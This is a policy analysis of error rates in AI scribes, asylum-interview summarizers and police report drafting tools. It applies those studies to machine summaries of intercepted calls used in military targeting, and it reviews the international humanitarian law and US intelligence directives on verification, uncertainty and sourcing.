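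A linguist has to judge whether a speaker said *jueves* or *jefe*, whether *bomba* means a pump here, whether a faint *-sh* turns "I know" into "I don't know", and whether a remark was a joke. Links make this faster for long calls. Five 15-second clips take 75 seconds to play, so a linguist could check five claims from a ten-minute call in about an eighth of the time it would take to play the whole call. But a linguist who plays only the clips will miss anything important that neither the summary nor the clips include. For a one-minute call, the clips save no time, and the linguist should listen to the whole call. Experts in Kambhamettu and colleagues' study needed 10 to 25 minutes to check a typical 150-word summary and its links against a 300-word note in their own language, so checking the claims may take far longer than playing the clips.

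Even a perfect recording can't establish whether the caller or the person he quoted was telling the truth, or whether anyone came on Thursday. It may not show who was on the phone, though comparing it with other recordings of the same voice can help. It also can't establish whether "watermelon" meant fruit in that call, unless the speakers make the meaning clear. If a linguist guesses the meaning from earlier calls, the summary should link the guess to those calls.

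## Field studies of similar tools in medicine, asylum and policing

Doctors, asylum officials and police officers use software that turns conversations into text for official files. Outsiders can study these tools, at least in part, but they have no access to military systems. The civilian studies are therefore the closest available substitute for a field test of machine-written intercept summaries.

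How far the evidence from medicine applies to intercepted conversations depends largely on who can catch a mistake. A patient may read the note and object to it, and the doctor who signs it was in the room. The clinic may still have the recording, and a complaint may reach the people who run the software. A man whose phone is tapped doesn't know the summary exists, so he can't object to it.

### Clinical notes

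An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the clinician edits and signs. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis tried one and produced 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report what the physicians found when they checked 356 drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day:

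| What the physicians found | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Something important left out | 18% |
| Something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| A real remark misattributed or wrongly included | 9.3% |
| An error that could cause serious harm if nobody fixed it | 5.3% |

One draft contained an instruction for a patient to take a medicine for a month, but the doctor had set a condition for continuing it. The summary of the call about the pump also left out a condition, "if they open the road". The physicians were volunteers and worked from memory, so they will have missed some errors.

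The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians typically changed about 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. An untouched note may be a good draft that the physician read carefully or a bad one that the physician barely read, and the editing figures don't show which.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes rather than relying on memory. Most of the consultations came from existing research collections, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Language models proposed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third broke ties. At least one proposed error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled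 errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

The scribes had no patient records and sometimes invented a patient's name, sex or dates. Without those errors, the figure falls to 24.8%. Omissions appeared in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis despite the very different methods.

Several of the errors would be serious in an intercept summary. A heart test that the doctor still had to arrange was recorded as performed that day. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. When a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, one scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. In another consultation, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the splint as applied. Similarly, if a caller proposed a meeting and dropped the idea in the next sentence, an intercept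 summary could record that the caller attended it.

The 31.3% also depends on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues gave one model the same sample of possible errors with two different instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them when told to refute whatever it reasonably could, and 79% when told to be lenient. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. An army that buys a summarizer with a "5% error rate" would need to see the instructions the vendor gave its reviewers.

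### Doctors who put the doubt back

Clinicians also complain that AI-drafted notes sound too certain. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive," one told them. Others described drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, or included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come in to ask about it.

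Many of the same researchers compared AI drafts with the final versions of 62,811 sections of clinical notes in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians replaced unhedged wording with hedged wording in 4,803 sections, and hedged wording with unhedged wording in 3,135. The most common single substitution was "possibly" for "likely".

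This suggests that the drafts were somewhat overconfident, but nobody compared them with the recordings. Some of the added hedges may protect the doctor rather than reflect what anyone said. One specialist told Guo and colleagues that writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" was legal protection. Still, a clinician who remembers saying "possibly" can put it back, while an analyst who wasn't on the call has no reason to think that a word is missing.

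Clinicians also change how they speak to help the software. Some describe a rash aloud when a patient only points to it, or recap the whole plan at the end of the visit. Callers under surveillance won't do this for an intelligence service, and some will deliberately make their conversations harder to interpret.

Abridge, whose scribe the Irvine clinicians used, advertises links from the note to the transcript and recording. None of these studies reports how often clinicians opened such links or played back the audio, so the best evidence on whether readers follow links still comes from experiments.

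### Consultations through an interpreter

An AI scribe can also copy a human interpreter's mistakes. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had three medical students act out five consultations in Spanish and English, with 20 scripted interpreting errors. One scribe copied 11 of the errors into its notes and the other copied 12. Of the 10 errors in interpreting what the patient said, they copied 8 and 10 respectively.

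In one scene, the patient said that he didn't hear well, but the interpreter left this out, and one scribe's note then falsely stated that there were "no other hearing problems". In another scene, the interpreter left out that a child wheezed, but one scribe still recorded the wheezing because the original Spanish was on the recording. A summarizer given only the interpreter's English would have had no information about the wheezing.

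Twenty scripted errors are too few for reliable percentages. The researchers also saw only the finished notes, so they couldn't tell whether a scribe had failed to recognize the Spanish or had recognized it but used the English.

### What the scribes improve

The benefits are real but mostly modest. In a randomized trial of 238 physicians, cited in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, one AI scribe cut documentation time by 9.5%. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that emergency patients whose doctors used a scribe were more likely to give them the top rating for taking time to listen (82.0% against 76.6%). That study adjusted for other differences but didn't assign scribes at random.

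Notes written by AI scribes may also be more thorough than clinicians' own. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67, against 4.83). A larger test by the Veterans Health Administration, described in HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*, compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Fox and colleagues report that the AI notes scored lower on every measure of quality.

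Intelligence services could gain more from automated summaries than clinics do, because doctors without an AI scribe still write notes, whereas most intercepted calls would otherwise not be transcribed or summarized.

### Asylum claims

Members of Respond Crisis Translation, a coalition of more than 2,500 translators who help migrants, found most of the known translation errors in asylum cases while working on those cases. In the best-known example, a program translating an Afghan woman's statement from Dari changed "I" to "we" throughout. Rest of World reported in 2023 that the translator Mirkhail found the error while reviewing the documents. Another translator told the PBS NewsHour, in OPB's *Lost in translation*, that the change made the statement inconsistent with the woman's first interview, which was enough for the judge to reject her case.

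Replacing "I" with "we" is an easy error to miss because every sentence still makes sense. In an intercept, the same change would turn "I went to the depot" into evidence of a group.

Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes a woman who said that she had been abused by *mi jefe*. The phrase literally means "my boss", but she was using it colloquially to mean her father. A literal translator would identify the wrong man as her abuser, even when working from a perfect transcript.

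These accounts can't show how common such errors are, because translators see the cases people bring them, often when something has gone wrong. The group also has an interest in promoting human translation.

The one widely repeated number, 40%, is very weak because it is not a measured error rate. Context, a news site, reported a translator's estimate, from recollection, that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. In Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, a translator predicts instead that relying on machine translation would make "at least 40%" of asylum decisions incorrect.

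### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office has tested a tool much closer to one that summarises intercepts. It condenses transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide the claims. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of about a third. In a sample, their decisions were about as good as those of officials without it.

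But before anyone used the summaries, specialists checked all of them and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The result on decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check. Even then, about six of the 26 users who answered a survey (23%) weren't fully confident in the summaries. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by Context that half the officials who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information.

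The summaries contained no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said that this largely canceled the time saved. They presumably had to search dozens of pages to find the answer that a sentence was based on, and an analyst would have the same trouble with a long call if its summary had no references.

The tool went into regular use in April 2026. A member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials. In his written answer, *Asylum*, Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. He didn't mention specialists screening each summary first, as they had in the pilot.

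In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign briefing that calls for the tool's suspension, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that officials don't have to verify the tool's output against the source. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because someone can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. Someone who reads the summary first may also read the transcript with the summary's version of events in mind. Alsherif and Deen also say that applicants aren't told about the tool and can't see or correct the summaries of their own interviews.

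### Police reports from body cameras

Draft One, made by the American company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to draft police reports from the audio from an officer's body camera. It does not use the video. The officer edits the draft, fills in bracketed gaps, signs a statement that he has reviewed it, and copies the text into the report.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the first draft disappears when the officer closes the window. An Axon product manager had said publicly that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs show that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed.

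When software writes the first version of a police report, the draft is the only evidence of what the software got wrong and whether the officer noticed. A court can find a mistake by comparing the final report with the camera recording, but without the draft it can't tell whether the program or the officer made it. Taylor and colleagues could report that physicians left 14.9% of notes untouched only because the vendor had recorded the edits. Axon's defense of not keeping drafts, quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, is that police have long kept only the final, approved report, but officers wrote those reports themselves.

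EFF opposes police use of the product, and its investigation doesn't give an error rate. It does raise a reasonable concern that a program could report "yeah" as agreement, or even a confession, when the speaker only meant to show that they were listening. A summary of an intercepted conversation could make the same mistake. Some departments report that the product saves time, and others report no savings.

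California's Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires police to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. Utah also passed a disclosure law in 2025. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept reports written with AI.

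### Four chances to catch an error

The fields differ in how many chances they offer to find a mistake after the software has made it:

| Field | Can the speaker correct the text? | Was the reader there? | Does the source survive? | Do errors come back as feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Often, if the patient reads the note | Yes | Depends on the vendor | Sometimes, through edits, complaints and later visits |
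| Asylum | A translated statement, if someone spots the error, but not a Home Office summary | Not necessarily | Usually, as a transcript or the original statement | Slowly, through quality checks and appeals |
| Police reports | Indirectly, through a defense lawyer | Yes | The recording usually does, but Draft One deletes its draft | Sometimes, in court |
| Target nomination | No | Almost never | Sometimes, for a limited time | Rarely |

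AI scribes in medicine don't always keep the original audio either. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) note that scribe vendors have no common standard for keeping it. Deleting the audio quickly protects patients' privacy but makes later checks impossible, so they suggest keeping it at least until the clinician has approved the transcript.

Clinics can get feedback on mistaken summaries more easily than militaries can in target nomination. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examined user reports for safety problems, and physicians described invented diagnoses, symptoms and medication advice. A vendor can use such reports to fix the software, but if a mistaken summary of an intercepted conversation contributes to a strike, the people best able to correct it may have been killed.

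These differences could make the same software more dangerous in targeting. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, roughly the rate at Davis. If doctors catch 80% of these errors because they were in the room, 1% of final notes still contain one. If analysts catch only 20% because they weren't on the call, 4% of final summaries do, four times as many. Both catch rates are invented for illustration.

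Other differences suggest that the civilian figures are too pessimistic for target nomination. A two-sentence summary of a short call contains fewer claims that could be wrong than a long clinical note with sections for allergies, examinations and plans. A service can also record the two ends of a call separately, so it can avoid confusing a husband with his wife, as a scribe might in a crowded room. Finally, a target nomination should rest on more than one source, while a wrong dose in a clinical note can harm a patient by itself.

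Error rates for summaries of intercepts could therefore be higher or lower than the clinical percentages. The kinds of error are more likely to be similar, because summaries have reported plans as completed acts and doubts as facts both in clinics and in controlled tests.

The number of reported errors is an even worse basis for comparison. The Davis physicians could report omissions in 18% of drafts because they remembered what the drafts had left out. An analyst who never heard a call can't report what its summary omits, so a military program with almost no reported errors may be less accurate than a medical scribe tool with hundreds.

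## Rules on uncertainty, sources and verification

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 50, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and Article 52 has a similar rule for places that civilians normally use, such as houses and schools. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, so it can matter legally whether the visitor in the first invented call was bringing a pump or a bomb.

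The presumption helps only if the person deciding on the attack knows there is doubt. A summary can remove every sign of that doubt, for example by turning "I heard that maybe he's coming on Thursday with the pump" into "A man will deliver a bomb on Thursday." Courts and military lawyers generally judge commanders by the information reasonably available at the time, not by what turned out to be true. A commander who relied on the summary might therefore have acted lawfully even if the man was a civilian delivering a real pump.

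Several countries that rely heavily on intercepts never joined the treaty. Customary law still applies to them. It consists of rules that states follow because they consider themselves legally bound. In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) included the duty to verify targets, in civil wars as well as wars between states. States differ more over what to do about doubt:

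| State | Additional Protocol I | Position on doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Party | The presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information |
| Ukraine and Russia | Parties | The treaty's presumption binds both |
| United States | Signed but never ratified | Since 2023, the Pentagon's manual has required a presumption of protection |
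| Israel | Never signed | In a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, the Supreme Court required careful verification in cases of doubt |
| Iran | Signed but never ratified | Customary law applies |

Earlier editions of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Under the July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military targets. But a machine-generated summary such as "A man will deliver a bomb" is also available information, and it seems to indicate that the man is a military target.

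### Whether someone has to listen

Britain defines "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Other states use similar definitions. The treaty doesn't mention recordings, so a lawyer who thinks somebody must listen to a call when it is available has to base that argument on the word "feasible".

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty accepts that commanders depend on information from others, but holds that even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more. If the intercepted call is already stored and linked to the file, playing it is about the easiest way to get more. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. It concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their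 forces to use the available technical means to identify targets.

The same committee called the duty "high but not absolute" and left commanders some discretion over which resources to use. Lawyers who favor a narrower duty can build on this by arguing that an hour of drone footage may resolve more doubt than ten minutes of audio, and that a linguist rechecking one nomination isn't listening for the next ambush. The Pentagon's manual gives commanders even more discretion, because a precaution is not feasible if the commander determines that it would put the mission at risk or increase the danger to his own forces.

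Whether it is practicable for a person to check the calls depends on which ones must be heard. Nobody could listen to everything that software summarizes. But suppose an army nominates 300 planned targets in a week, and each nomination cites three four-minute calls. Playing them all takes 60 hours, or six hours for each of ten linguists. If careful checking takes three times as long as listening, each linguist needs 18 hours. That is a real burden, but it is hard to call it impracticable when the alternative is to attack people on the basis of calls that nobody has heard. Waiting for a linguist will often be impracticable for troops already under fire.

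Israel requires an Arabic-speaking officer to review translated calls, which suggests that its army considers such reviews practicable, though a policy can be stricter than the law. A force that has cut its linguists could truthfully say that it has nobody to listen to the calls. The committee's point about an effective system suggests that this excuse shouldn't always be accepted, but no treaty sets a minimum number of linguists.

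### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies have much more detailed rules about expressing doubt. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issues them as numbered directives. Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts who express a probability to use these terms:

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
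| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, and confidence is how sound the basis for that judgment is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst can also think an attack is very likely but have low confidence in that judgment because the only evidence comes from one untested informant. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers could confuse them.

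In the call about the road, the woman told her sister, "He said maybe he will bring it if the road is open." With the invented figures used earlier, the chance of a delivery was 25%. An analyst who accepted those figures would write, "The man is unlikely to bring the item." The analyst could add in a separate sentence, "We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one secondhand remark."

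These terms are for expressing the analyst's judgment, not for paraphrasing the caller. A program that changed the woman's "maybe" to "unlikely" would attribute to her a probability she never gave. The scale sensibly omits both "maybe" and "possible", since Petridis and colleagues found the largest gap between models and people on "possible". An intercept summary should therefore keep "maybe", and the analyst should state the probability separately.

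Directive 203 also requires analysts to distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgments, and to acknowledge significant evidence against their conclusions. The remark that Marco's parcel was a birthday present would be such evidence. Analysts should also describe what affects the quality of a source, such as possible deception or technical aspects of the collection, which would presumably include a bad phone line.

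### Source references

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires numbered endnotes. Each one must identify its source precisely enough for a reader to find and retrieve it, and should refer to the "most original source" that presents the information "in a form appropriate for use in analysis".

The most original source for a phone call is the recording. But an agency could argue that Arabic audio is not in an appropriate form for an analyst who knows only English, and that the translation is the right source to cite. The endnote would then lead readers to an English text, and they could trace the call back to the audio only if that text linked to it.

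The rule on keeping sources has a similar gap. An agency must preserve a record of a source its analysts cite for at least a year if the source changes, is short-lived or falls outside the agency's policy for systematic storage. A stored recording of a call may meet none of these conditions, in which case the agency could delete the audio on the schedule its storage policy sets.

A machine summary without hedges or references would comply poorly with both directives. The summary of the woman's call is an example: "A man will bring an item when the road opens."

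| Requirement | Problem with the summary | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Express uncertainty (203) | "Will" and "when" leave no doubt | Keep "maybe" and "if", and let the analyst add a probability |
| Describe the source's quality (203) | No mention of hearsay or machine translation | "Secondhand, from one call; a linguist has checked the translation" |
| Separate information from judgment (203) | A prediction looks like something the caller said | Quote the woman, then state the analyst's conclusion |
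| Identify a retrievable source (206) | No reference | The call's number and the time in the recording |

An analyst could still use this summary in a report that appears to meet every requirement. He could cite the summary by its number, write that a delivery is "very likely", and add in the next sentence that he has moderate confidence. "Very likely" would still be wrong, because a program removed the "maybe" before he read the text. Both directives govern what analysts do with the information they have, and he can't report a doubt he doesn't know about.

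### Whether the directives apply

The two directives probably don't cover the summary itself. Directive 203 applies to "analytic products", a term it doesn't define. The 2004 law behind it, which ODNI quotes on its website, concerns "finished intelligence products". A translated or summarized call is usually raw reporting, from which analysts make finished products. The file entry "Courier" is harder to classify because it looks like a database label but is a judgment about what a man does.

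Directive 206 is narrower, covering types of assessment that an agency has designated, reviews and sends to outside readers. An intercept summary would normally be a source for such an assessment. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) extends proper sourcing to "all analytic products", but it relies on Directive 206 for the details, and a translation probably still doesn't count as analysis under it.

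Another reason targeting staff may be outside the rules is that the directives bind only the intelligence community, which American law defines by listing its member organizations. The list includes the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services, but not the combatant commands that run wars. A command can adopt the same standards in its own orders, and some of its analysts may belong to an agency on the list.

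Even where the directives apply, they allow for urgency. Analysts adjust how they apply Directive 203 to suit the deadline and the type of source. Under Directive 206, an agency can send out a product without full source information in "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations", as long as it reissues the product with the sources within 30 days. If the product supports a strike on a target of opportunity, the sources could therefore arrive four weeks after the strike.

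The Joint Chiefs' target development standards apply to nominations more directly than Directives 203 and 206 do, and they require a target folder to include its sources. The directives are therefore more useful for judging the quality of an intercept summary than for proving that a bad one breaks the rules.

### Rules for AI in American intelligence

ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies more directly to these summaries because it isn't limited to finished analysis. Intelligence staff remain accountable for decisions based on AI output and must be able to challenge and reject it. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. They must also keep an AI system's outputs traceable to its inputs and, when relevant, design the system so that staff can comply with Directives 203 and 206. A summarizer that discarded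 its links to the audio would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, even if nobody considers its summaries analytic products.

The exceptions are broad, though. Agencies need to maintain traceability only "to the maximum extent practicable", and can omit the notice about AI for operational or security reasons. They can also waive minimum risk practices if they report the waiver, normally within three days. The directive sets no acceptable error rate for a translation or summary.

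A notice that AI had produced the report might have warned the officers who were preparing to board the Chinese ship. But the analyst worked for a special operations command, which isn't on the legal list, so the requirement to include a notice may not have applied.

Analysts who use AI on public material have a more specific rule. According to Federal News Network, ODNI signed a standard on 2 December 2024 for citing open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services. Pangea Research explains that analysts must cite an AI tool as a source, with details such as its version and the prompt, because the same model can produce a different summary from a different prompt. No equivalent public standard seems to exist for intercepts. Analysts may therefore have to document more when AI summarizes a newspaper article for a covered product than when it summarizes an intercepted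 call.

The Trump administration amended Directive 505 after a change in diversity policy but kept these requirements. The directive's risk rules are still based on a Biden-era memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so they could change if the memorandum does. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes all three directives and has a notice that the policies are being reviewed for compliance with executive direction.

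In December 2025, Congress ordered the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set standards for testing models in proportion to their risk, including benchmarks for common uses. The amended law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, lists machine translation among these uses but not speech recognition or summarization, though the list isn't exhaustive. Agency heads must also track how well their AI performs. If they do this with real intercepts, they will have the error rates that outsiders lack. But the provision on testing doesn't require them to publish the results, and it doesn't apply to the parts of the Pentagon outside the intelligence community.

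### The Pentagon's rules

The Defense Department has had six principles for responsible AI since 2021, including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the principles are in a memo, not a binding department instruction.

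A review directed by Czyz and published on 14 October 2026 surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were still at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and it isn't clear from the news reports whether any of them summarizes intercepts.

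The office that promotes the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

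New purchasing rules from October 2026 address accuracy more directly. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, language models should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and contractors get 15 business days to answer a notice about output that seems to break the rules. The rules carry out a White House policy against ideological bias in AI. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes that the policy exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there too. It is unclear how the Pentagon will treat such systems.

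An intercept summary should report what a caller said even if it was false, so a contract for a summarizer would need to require faithfulness to the recording rather than factual accuracy. A model trained to put facts first might correct the caller's statement, and the analyst would never learn that the caller was mistaken or lying.

Other Pentagon policies dealt with misidentified targets. A 2022 action plan on civilian harm and a December 2023 department instruction called for measures against confirmation bias in targeting and for specialist staff to help commands. In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon began to dismantle the offices behind this work. Congress had already written one of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law, but the center can't do much to help analysts question translations if it has few staff.

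### The missing shared standard

The published rules mostly support the claim, reported by Lillis and Cohen, that American agencies share no standard for verifying AI output. Directives 203 and 206 set shared standards for analysis, whether a person or a program drafted it, but they apply only within the intelligence community. The 2025 law also requires common tests for AI models in that community.

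Testing a model does not verify its individual outputs. A translation program could score 97% on a benchmark and still write "bomb" for "pump" in the call an analyst is reading. To catch that error, an agency would need a rule on when someone must check the translation against the recording, who is qualified to do it, and what record that person must leave. None of the American directives described here contains such a rule.

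### Britain and the European Union

British intelligence agencies are exempt from many of the government's rules on AI, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026. The campaign group concludes that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences", but it had to rely largely on leaks, procurement notices and public statements because the agencies work in secret.

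Despite the exemptions, the agencies are still subject to other laws. The Investigatory Powers Act governs interception, which an independent commissioner oversees. The Ministry of Defence also has an internal directive on dependable AI. Because Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, its forces must do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever software their analysts use.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. It classifies some systems that help officials examine asylum claims as high-risk, so an EU government that used a program to summarize asylum interviews might have to document it, test its accuracy and arrange human oversight. The Act would require none of this if an army used the same program only to summarize intercepted calls for target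 folders.
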